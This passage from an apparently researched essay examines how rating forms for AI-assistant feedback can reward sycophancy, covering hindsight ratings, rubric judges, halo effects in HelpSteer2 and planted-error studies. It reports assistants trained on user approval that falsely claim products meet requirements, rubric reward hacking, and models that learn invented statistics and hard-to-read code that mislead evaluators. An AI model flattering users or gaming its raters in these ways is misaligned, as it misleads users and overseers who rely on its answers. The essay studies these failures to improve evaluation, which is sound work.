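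Glaese and colleagues rated Sparrow's answers true or mostly true around 80% of the time, and participants found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in around 70% of conversations. Keeping the two ratings separate would show if users trusted an assistant more than its accuracy warranted. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate Sparrow, not to train it.

Dividing the questions can also leave raters unaware of criteria that other raters apply. In a different part of the project, raters chose the best of several answers, and those choices did go into training. Many of these raters had never checked answers against Sparrow's rules. Glaese and colleagues suspect that some of them unknowingly chose answers that broke a rule.

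### A worked example

Suppose the resident tells the assistant she has until Friday to decide how to vote, and asks whether closing the high street will be good for the shops. The vote is on Thursday. A flattering answer praises her for thinking it through, confirms the Friday deadline and assures her that the shops will benefit. A blunt answer tells her that she has the date wrong and that the effect on the shops is disputed, then gives one reason on each side.

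A short form for rating these answers might look like this:

| Question | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: are the factual claims true? | Contains a false claim that could change what the user does | Contains only minor errors | Contains no errors, after a check of every claim |
| Helpfulness: does the answer serve the user's purpose? | Leaves the user no better off, or worse off | Serves part of the purpose | Serves the whole purpose |
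| Bias: does the answer treat a contested question fairly? | Presents one side as settled | Mentions the other side but plays it down | Treats both sides fairly |
| Satisfaction: how much did you like the answer? | Disliked it | Neither liked nor disliked it | Liked it a lot |

Raters use 1 and 3 for cases in between and can choose "can't tell" for any question. A high score for bias means the answer has little bias. Unlike HelpSteer's correctness question, the accuracy question doesn't cover completeness, which is rated under helpfulness and bias.

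The resident fills in the whole form for both answers. An annotator who has the council's notice of the vote answers the first three questions. Their scores, which are invented, might be:

| Question | Flattering answer: resident | Flattering answer: annotator | Blunt answer: resident | Blunt answer: annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bias | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
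| Satisfaction | 4 | – | 1 | – |

The flattering answer wins by 4 to 1 if the developer keeps only the resident's satisfaction score, and it still wins on every question if the developer keeps all four of her scores. This is because she believes the vote is on Friday and may mistake agreement for balance, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Separate questions help here only because someone who knows the date answers them.

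The annotator's separate scores give the developer a reason to reward the blunt answer and a record that the resident disliked it. The content is right, so the developer could look for an answer that makes the same correction more kindly. The developer could not tell from a single low score whether the answer needed a gentler tone or different facts.

### Rating an answer after its outcome

The resident might give a very different rating on Friday, when she finds the polling station closed. For a hindsight rating, the rater and question can stay the same, but the rater answers after seeing the results of following the advice.

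Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why timing matters. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant's answer shapes that expectation. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

immediate: E_b[ U(s, a) ]  hindsight: E_w[ U(s, a) ]

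Here a is what the user does after the conversation, s is the true state of affairs (such as whether the television has 8K resolution), and U is how well the action turns out for the user. E_b averages over what the user believes about s after reading the answer, and E_w averages over what an independent source indicates about s.

Suppose U is 1 if the television meets the user's requirement and −1 if it does not. If the assistant falsely claims that it does and she becomes 90% sure, the immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. The assistant can raise the immediate value by making her more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better decision.

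Waiting for thousands of real purchases would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated both the customer and the outcome with a language model. In each interaction, the assistant could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The customer asked questions, chose a product or none, and learned something about the result. The same model then compared two interactions and picked the better one. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and trained small open models on either immediate or hindsight judgements.

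Training on immediate judgements steadily raised satisfaction while the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. Some of the resulting answers falsely claimed that a product met the customer's requirement. Training on hindsight judgements raised both satisfaction and true value.

The researchers then tested the two kinds of trained assistant with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The true value was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met the requirement.

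| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight judgements | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter even when the wording of the question stays the same, at least where a plain fact soon shows whether the advice was good. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the change was small. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate judgements and 0.667 after training on hindsight judgements.

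Much advice never produces such a clear result. The resident would discover the wrong date but might never learn which arguments the assistant left out. Asking users about long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI said it would after the GPT-4o update, is also a weaker check than the one Liang and colleagues used. Their participants learned the relevant fact before rating again, whereas a user can stay satisfied for months with a mistake nobody points out.

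### Judging rules and passages

An overall question can also be too broad for raters to answer consistently. To train Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues divided the requirements for good behaviour into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They showed a participant one rule, asked them to get the assistant to break it, and then asked them to judge whether it had. They discarded "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". They trained a separate reward model to predict rule violations.

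Before choosing the best reply in the comparison task, raters judged whether each answer that cited a web page was plausible, meaning "reasonable, on topic, could be true", and whether the cited evidence supported it. Both judgments are easier than deciding whether the answer is true, because the rater needs only the text on the screen. But an answer can meet both criteria and still be false if the cited page is wrong.

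To test specific rules against a broad one, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations in which participants tried to make the assistant either break one particular rule or say anything harmful. Other raters then checked the conversations against all the rules, with two raters for each conversation and rule. They agreed more often on whether the assistant had broken any specific harm rule than on whether it had said something harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Participants with a specific rule were also better at finding violations of it. The broad instruction still led to at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered.

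The rules also helped in training. When Glaese and colleagues trained the assistant only on raters' overall choices, raters preferred its answers much more often, but it also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations. A developer could write a similar rule against accepting a user's false claim, and a rater could check whether an answer broke it even if the answer was charming.

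*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that prohibitions are a better basis for training than preferences. According to the paper, a rater who picks the better answer has to combine many considerations into one choice, and agreement with the user survives because it looks like quality. Its conclusion that no amount of preference data can solve the problem is too strong, since the reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues favoured agreement on only a minority of questions. The argument is still a reason to ask directly whether an answer gave in to a false claim, rather than relying on overall preference to reveal it.

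Raters can also point to the part of an answer that is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a question, some reference passages and one answer. Annotators marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any statement that was false or that the passages did not support. If the answer left out important information, they marked where the passages contained it. They labelled each error by type and did not use a numerical scale.

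Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on these marks, one for each group of errors. The relevance model scored parts of sentences, the factual model scored sentences, and the completeness model scored the entire answer. The researchers illustrate the benefit with an answer claiming that water takes longer to boil at high altitude because it boils at a lower temperature there. The first claim is false and the second is true. An overall score would reward or penalise both together, whereas the factual model can penalise the first and reward the second.

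A second experiment by Wu and colleagues tested only the effect of scoring smaller units of text. They trained GPT-2, an older model, to write less toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity detector to score either the whole text or each sentence as the model wrote it. The average worst-case toxicity score was 0.192 without this training, 0.130 with whole-text scores and 0.081 with sentence scores. Since both versions used the same detector, sentence scores did better because they located the toxicity more precisely.

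Passage marking would work well on the resident's original half-page. An annotator could mark the compliment as irrelevant and the date as false, and flag the answer as incomplete because it left out the arguments against closing the street. The omission is the hardest of these to spot because there is no sentence to mark. Wu and colleagues' annotators could find omissions because they had the relevant passages to check against, but few people rating an assistant's everyday answers have such a reference.

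### LLM judges

People take a long time to answer several questions about every sentence, so researchers have increasingly used LLM judges instead. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They wanted to reduce the ambiguity of a single quality score.

For instruction-following, GPT-4 had to "Evaluate alignment between output and intent" on a scale from 1 ("Irrelevant") through 3 ("Partial Compliance") to 5 ("Comprehensive Compliance"), with a short description of each point. Cui and colleagues call an answer truthful if it fits the facts and does not contradict itself, and honest if it admits what the model doesn't know. A lucky guess stated with complete confidence could be truthful without being honest. GPT-4 scored four answers to the same request together, which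 made its standards more consistent, and wrote a reason for each score.

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on a single overall score that GPT-4 gave separately. Both also learned from other preference data. On three of four sets of human choices, the two models' accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point. On the fourth, the model trained on the averaged scores predicted people's choices 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for the other. This advantage may not come from scoring each quality separately, because GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it gave the separate scores but not when it gave the overall score. The tests also measured only agreement with people's overall preferences, so they could not show whether separate scores make a reward model less easily swayed by flattery.

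In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues objected that GPT-4's ratings were hard to trust when nobody had checked them against human judgement. Later researchers have kept the LLM judge but given it narrower questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had language models write a checklist, or rubric, for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific requests. Each rubric had 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The models based the criteria on a reference answer so that the judge had something definite to check.

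In one version, the judge answered each question and a formula combined the results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The second version did best overall, so telling the judge what to consider helped more than keeping a separate number for each criterion. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise and contained correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each request. Any form that asks the same few questions about every answer could have the same weakness, although human raters may fill in details that a small LLM judge misses.

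Training with rubrics raised scores on HealthBench by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that scored answers without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In a follow-up test, a model trained on plain scores got 23.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric written from one. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which may favour models trained with rubrics, and it does not test for sycophancy.

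Rubrics can list faults as well as merits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubrics in which some criteria have negative weights, so an answer earns reward by not meeting them. A rubric for the resident's question could include "confirms that the vote is on Friday" as a negative criterion, but whoever wrote it would have to know the right date.

A model may also learn to score well with its judge without improving. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 requests, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. After training, the model's answers met every criterion on 30 of the 81 requests kept aside for testing, up from 21. When a different judge graded fresh answers, the result was in the same direction but inconclusive.

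The choice of criteria can also introduce sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, instructions that make a judge give too much weight to helpfulness can encourage uncritical compliance, and too much weight on user autonomy can encourage deference to the user's judgement over the facts. None of the instructions they examined mentioned sycophancy. A helpfulness score can therefore become another measure of user approval, unless the judge treats disagreement as sometimes helpful.

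### What developers disclose

The most detailed rating forms date from 2022 to 2024, and leading developers publish little about the ones they use now. OpenAI was already training on several separate signals when it updated GPT-4o, but it did not give the questions, scales or weights in its account of the update. The updated model was nevertheless sycophantic, so separate signals do not prevent sycophancy if the wrong one gains too much influence.

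Some policy researchers have asked for more disclosure. Three former US consumer-protection officials wrote a list of measures and questions about sycophancy, published by Georgetown Law (2025). Among other measures, they suggest that companies audit their training data "for implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery" and publish the findings. They also ask what percentage of training data rewards agreement, flattery or emotional reinforcement.

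Separate ratings would make the question in Georgetown Law's list easier to answer, though the list does not ask companies to collect them. A company that stored only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could count how often users approved of answers that agreed with them, but it would have to check those answers to find out how many were wrong.

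## Whether raters keep the judgements apart

In the worked example, the resident scored the flattering answer above the blunt one on all four questions. She may have judged each quality separately and been wrong about the facts, or she may have let her overall impression of each answer determine all four of its scores. Psychologists call the second possibility the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Thorndike and quotes a common definition: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". One quality can also influence the rating of another, as when a fluent answer seems more accurate than it is.

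If the resident's accuracy score is only a copy of her satisfaction score with some random error, it adds no information. The total is satisfaction plus error whatever weights the developer gives the two scores, so the flattering answer still gets the higher score. A partial halo does less harm. Suppose her accuracy score a is half truth, t, and half satisfaction, s. A developer who knew this could recover the truth as t = 2a − s. But the calculation would double any random error in a, and in practice nobody knows the proportions.

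### The HelpSteer2 scores

The clearest published figures come from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which at least three annotators scored each answer on five qualities. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the helpfulness scores and the scores for each other quality. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. They also measured agreement between annotators, using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

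| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 agreement at first | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
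| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

Better guidelines explain only part of the rise in agreement. Wang and colleagues worked with their supplier to clarify awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the request itself is unclear. But they also kept only the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most on each answer, and the supplier removed annotators who often disagreed with others. They then dropped answers on which the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. These steps excluded about half of all annotations, so the agreement of 0.79 applies only to the annotations they kept, and a new group of annotators would probably agree less.

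Verbosity scores were almost unrelated to helpfulness scores, so the annotators clearly did not give every quality the same score. But this is weak evidence against a halo effect, because an annotator who likes an answer has no reason to raise its verbosity score. Coherence is a better comparison, since more coherence is always better. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.498, but this may partly reflect how little the coherence scores varied. Most answers were close to the maximum, with an average of 3.64 out of 4, and both correlation and agreement tend to be low when scores barely vary. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the similar point that an LLM judge's reliability figure depends partly on the answers scored.

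Correctness and helpfulness are the most important pair here. Their correlation is 0.943, which squares to 0.889, so each score accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other. Someone who saw only an answer's correctness score could usually predict its helpfulness score to within about half a point on the five-point scale.

The first HelpSteer dataset shows the same overlap. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points.

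### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Some of the unshared 11% must be random error. Two annotators can give the same answer different scores, and such random disagreement lowers the correlation between any two qualities. A standard statistical method can estimate what the correlation would be without it.

The first step is to find the reliability of an average of several ratings. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

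R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.79, which treats the agreement figure as the reliability of one annotator, and k at 3, R is 2.37 / 2.58, or about 0.92. The second step divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = 0.943 / √(0.92 × 0.92) ≈ 1.03

This assumes that the published correlation compares averages over three annotators. The result is above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Taken literally, the result would mean that helpfulness and correctness were the same quality.

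The most likely problem is the assumption that errors in the two scores are independent. In HelpSteer2, the same person gave both scores, so an annotator who misread the request or was in a generous mood would have moved both in the same direction. Such shared errors raise the observed correlation, but the correction treats all error as lowering it.

The numbers allow a rough estimate of how much error the two scores shared. If each average score is scaled to have a variance of 1, 0.92 of that is real variation between answers and 0.08 is error. The observed correlation of 0.943 is then the covariance of the real parts plus that of the errors. The real parts can contribute at most 0.92, so the errors must contribute at least 0.023, which requires them to have a correlation of about 0.3 or more. If instead each annotator's errors in the two scores were identical, the errors would contribute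 0.08 and the correlation between the real parts would be 0.863 / 0.92, or about 0.94. The correlation corrected for error therefore lies between about 0.94 and 1.

Even this range cannot show how much of the correlation comes from the halo effect. If the same confident prose impressed all three annotators, they would have agreed with one another, and the calculation would count their shared mistake as real variation. Averaging over more annotators would not fix this, because it only removes errors they do not share.

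This high correlation may also be largely real. Wrong answers rarely help, and HelpSteer2's questions overlap by design. Its correctness question includes completeness, and its guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating". In one of the guidelines' examples, an answer to a request for eczema treatments says the reader's body and soul may be tainted. It gets 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, and it is hard to see how a careful annotator could put the two scores much further apart.

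Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in correlation from 0.853 to 0.943 between the two datasets to better answers. Nearly all the answers in the second dataset were coherent, they argue, so helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. The first dataset had only one annotator for each answer, and averaging the ratings of several annotators in the second would also have raised the correlation by reducing random error. There is some evidence that the helpfulness scores tracked truth. When the researchers trained a model with DPO on pairs chosen by helpfulness alone, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.603 to 0.632.

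All these figures describe ordinary answers, which limits their use for studying sycophancy. Pleasant but false answers may be a small share of any general dataset. If so, the overall correlation would be nearly the same whether annotators scored all of them correctly or were misled by all of them.

### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation tried separate ratings long before AI assistants existed. Their standard method used two five-point scales, one for adequacy (how much of the original meaning a translation kept) and one for fluency (how well it read). A translation can be fluent but inaccurate. For example, an English translation of a German notice might read perfectly but say a vote is on Friday when the original says Thursday.

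Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues tested this method in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2007), an annual comparison of translation systems with more than 100 judges and over 81,000 judgements. Adequacy and fluency scores correlated so highly that the researchers suspected the distinction might be false, and they concluded that people "have a hard time separating these two aspects of translation".

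Agreement was also poor. Two judges gave the same fluency score 40% of the time, where chance would give 20%. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved, was therefore (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.25, for fluency. For adequacy it was 0.23. When the same judge scored a translation twice, kappa was still only 0.54 for fluency and 0.47 for adequacy. Agreement between judges was higher when they ranked whole translations from best to worst (0.37), and higher again when they ranked translations of a single phrase (0.54). Ranking was also faster, and Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the two scales with ranking.

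The precedent is less discouraging than it first appears, partly because the judges had almost no instructions. Nobody told them how many grammatical errors separated one level of fluency from the next, so many invented their own rules or used the scales to rank translations against each other. HelpSteer2's annotators had a written description of every point on every scale and agreed much better, although filtering raised their agreement and the weighted kappa used to measure it penalises near misses less. The high correlation may also have been partly real, as in HelpSteer2, because a system that garbles a sentence usually loses some of its meaning.

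Translation researchers have not settled whether judges should score meaning and grammar separately. *Separating Accuracy and Fluency Improves Machine Translation Evaluation*, an article in the trade publication Slator, reports that recent rounds of the main annual machine translation competition asked judges for one score covering both. The researchers it describes want to return to separate scores, as used in the 2016 competition, because a single score can hide a trade-off between the two.

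### Planted errors

A more direct test is to change one quality of an answer, keep the others the same, and see which scores change. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers to 40 everyday questions. Some were correct, some contained deliberate factual errors, and some had correct facts but bad spelling or grammar. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

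Judges compared the answers in pairs, first overall and then separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Wu and Aji converted the results into ratings using the Elo system, which was developed for chess. Ratings start at 1,000, and an answer rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of the time.

Asking crowdworkers separate questions made little difference. On the accuracy question, they gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. This might be a halo effect, or they might not have noticed the errors. A small group of annotators with postgraduate degrees did better at identifying the inaccurate answers.

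Separate questions helped GPT-4 more. When it judged answers overall, it rated 100-word answers with several minor errors above correct 50-word answers, by 1,206 to 1,096. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the shorter answers higher, by 1,158 to 993. Wu and Aji's proposal therefore worked for GPT-4, in the sense that length no longer outweighed correctness in its accuracy ratings.

GPT-4's three scores were still far from independent. The table gives its ratings of the 100-word answers.

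| Type of answer | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,200 | 1,384 | 1,415 |
| One minor factual error | 1,120 | 1,378 | 1,334 |
| Several minor factual errors | 993 | 1,248 | 1,200 |
| Several major factual errors | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes | 1,139 | 1,196 | 1,051 |
| Correct facts, grammatical mistakes | 1,018 | 908 | 560 |

Each step down in accuracy lowered the language rating about as much as the accuracy rating, although factual errors should have little effect on language. Major errors lowered the accuracy rating by 406 points and the language rating by 420. Grammatical mistakes lowered the accuracy rating by 182 points even though the facts were right. Part of the drop in language ratings may be legitimate, because the language question covered coherence and tone, and advice to practise Floga may not seem coherent. But a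 single minor error, typically an invented name or a wrong number, also lowered the language rating by 81 points, which is harder to explain without a halo effect.

Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 the three questions in separate queries, so it could not have copied one score from another. But it saw the whole answer each time, which seems to have let errors of one kind affect its scores for another. Crowdworkers had all three questions on one screen, so the study does not show whether they would have done better with one question at a time.

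*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) also found signs that human ratings of specific errors are biased. It suggests this is because readers may take a confidently worded statement as true and assume that complex language comes from someone knowledgeable. This can influence even a rater who is sincerely trying to judge accuracy. In the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain, ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust all fell for the persona that put accuracy first. This fits a halo effect, but it could equally mean that participants disliked the persona on all three counts.

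### LLM judges and human raters

Later studies of LLM judges have found similar overlap. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could explain why GPT-4o's scores for five qualities moved together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would mean the factor fully determined the score. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, compared with 0.33 for style, so GPT-4o's correctness scores contained some information of their own. Conciseness mostly followed a third factor.

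As with HelpSteer2, better answers may really have been more correct, more complete and better written, so overlapping scores do not prove a halo effect. Experiments that leave the thing being judged unchanged provide stronger evidence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked a language model to assess business models and added a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed them. The endorsement shifted the language model's assessments by 12–13 percentage points.

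The order of questions can also matter. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), judges based on GPT-4 scored article summaries for four qualities in a single reply. After giving one quality a high score, they scored the next much higher than human ratings would justify. Moving coherence to a different place in the list also changed its scores. A developer could randomise the order, but each score would still depend partly on the one before it.

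Judging each quality in a separate query avoids this, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so for its main results because of the risk of halo effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much separate queries help. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills. The raw correlations between skills were high, but good writers tend to be good at most skills. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model of how good each essay was and how strict each judge was, and checked whether the parts of the scores that the model could not explain were still correlated. On the resulting measure of halo, 0 means none.

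In a follow-up test on the six cheapest judges, scoring each skill in a separate query reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. This is the clearest measured effect of any remedy discussed here. The test was exploratory and was reported in a single-author preprint about essays, so the result may not transfer exactly to ratings of an assistant's answers. About half the halo remained, which is consistent with the spillover in Wu and Aji's results.

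Replacing people with LLM judges does not obviously make the problem worse. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that LLM judges had more halo than trained human raters, but the two groups had scored different essays and skills. When both scored the same two sets of English essays, the LLM judges had less halo. On the first set, their median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how they are calculated. When the statistical model was fitted to the same human raters alone, their halo estimates were between 0 and 0.26.

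### Testing a rating form

High agreement between raters does not show that they are judging the right quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's consistency and how well it measures the intended quality do not limit each other. Judges that were blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public test sets. The paper instead tests judges with edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not.

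A developer could test a rating form in the same way. For the flattering answer to the resident, the edits might be:

| Edit to the answer | Score that should change | Scores that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the day of the vote | Accuracy | Bias |
| Remove the compliment | Satisfaction, perhaps | Accuracy, bias |
| Add a sourced argument against closing the street | Bias | Accuracy |

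Each rater should see only one version, since someone who saw both would easily spot the edit. Raters also need to know the date of the vote, or an unchanged accuracy score may only mean that they missed the error. If they have the council's notice and still rate the charming version as more accurate than a plain version with the same mistake, a halo effect is the likely cause.

If several people have scored each answer, a developer can run another test without new answers by comparing one annotator's helpfulness scores with a different annotator's correctness scores. Suppose these correlate at 0.70 and a single annotator's reliability is 0.79 for both qualities. Correcting for unreliability then gives a correlation of 0.70 / 0.79, or 0.89. Unlike the 1.03 for HelpSteer2, this figure would not include the effect of one person's mood or misreading on both scores, because the two scores came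 from different people. A developer could do this calculation with HelpSteer2's individual scores.

The same reasoning favours asking different raters different questions. A rater asked only about accuracy has no satisfaction score to copy, but still sees the flattery, which could affect their score as the planted errors affected GPT-4's language scores. A developer could reduce this effect by showing accuracy raters only a list of the answer's factual claims.

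Researchers can also ask raters to justify a score. HelpSteer2's form had boxes to tick if an answer contained incorrect information, left out key information or failed to address a false premise in the request. Annotators could also say they were unsure about correctness because they could not verify an important claim. To tick the first box, an annotator has to have found an error, which is harder to do from a general impression. The boxes would also separate accuracy from completeness, and the one about false premises is close to a direct question about sycophancy. Wang and colleagues' published correlations cover only the scores, so they do not show whether annotators who ticked the boxes judged the qualities more separately.

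## Whether raters can judge accuracy and bias

A rater can score accuracy separately from every other quality and still judge it wrongly. Without the council's notice, the rater can judge an answer only by its wording, and an answer with the wrong day may sound as certain as one with the right day.

Two rates determine how useful an accuracy rating is for training. Let h be the share of true answers that raters mark as accurate, and f the share of false answers that they mark as accurate. If an answer gets a reward of 1 when marked accurate and 0 otherwise, being right raises the average reward by h − f. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time and a rater accepts every answer. The rater's verdicts are then correct 75% of the time, but h and f are both 1, so the ratings don't reward true answers more than false ones.

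### How a confident tone hides errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had several 2023 language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, simply or in complex language, and gave no such instruction for some answers. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error or other faults. The researchers then checked about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

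| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Share of false answers that crowdworkers missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real and that the checked answers were typical. The researchers found more errors in answers with a more confident tone, while the crowdworkers found fewer. Training on the crowdworkers' accuracy marks would therefore reward a model for sounding confident.

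The researchers' figures are based on only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20% and 25% is only two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is far too large for the small sample to explain. Complex language had much less effect than confidence on the errors that crowdworkers reported.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably looked up little. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a long list of possible faults. The halo effect may also have affected their ratings, since crowdworkers in the same study also marked down off-topic answers for factual errors. In a later study, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators again relied heavily on surface features, such as length, formality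 and the number of citations.

### Errors that training makes harder to spot

A model rewarded for convincing raters may learn to make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained. In one task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

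The researchers trained two versions of the first model, one with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before | After | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | After |
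|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When the reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. Their effort did not drop, as they used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators wrote.

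The training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. In most cases the shortened passage did not contain enough information for the model to work out the right answer. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training on Chatbot Arena preferences raised the model's true accuracy along with its reward.

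They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that the reward model lacked the passage because real raters can't read a long source for every answer. The results from people still show that readers who had the passage accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive enough. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such arguments. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and its remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

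### More time, sources and expertise

Three minutes is very little time, so one remedy is to give raters longer and let them search the web. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to judge a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first gave their own view, then read GPT-4's argument and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

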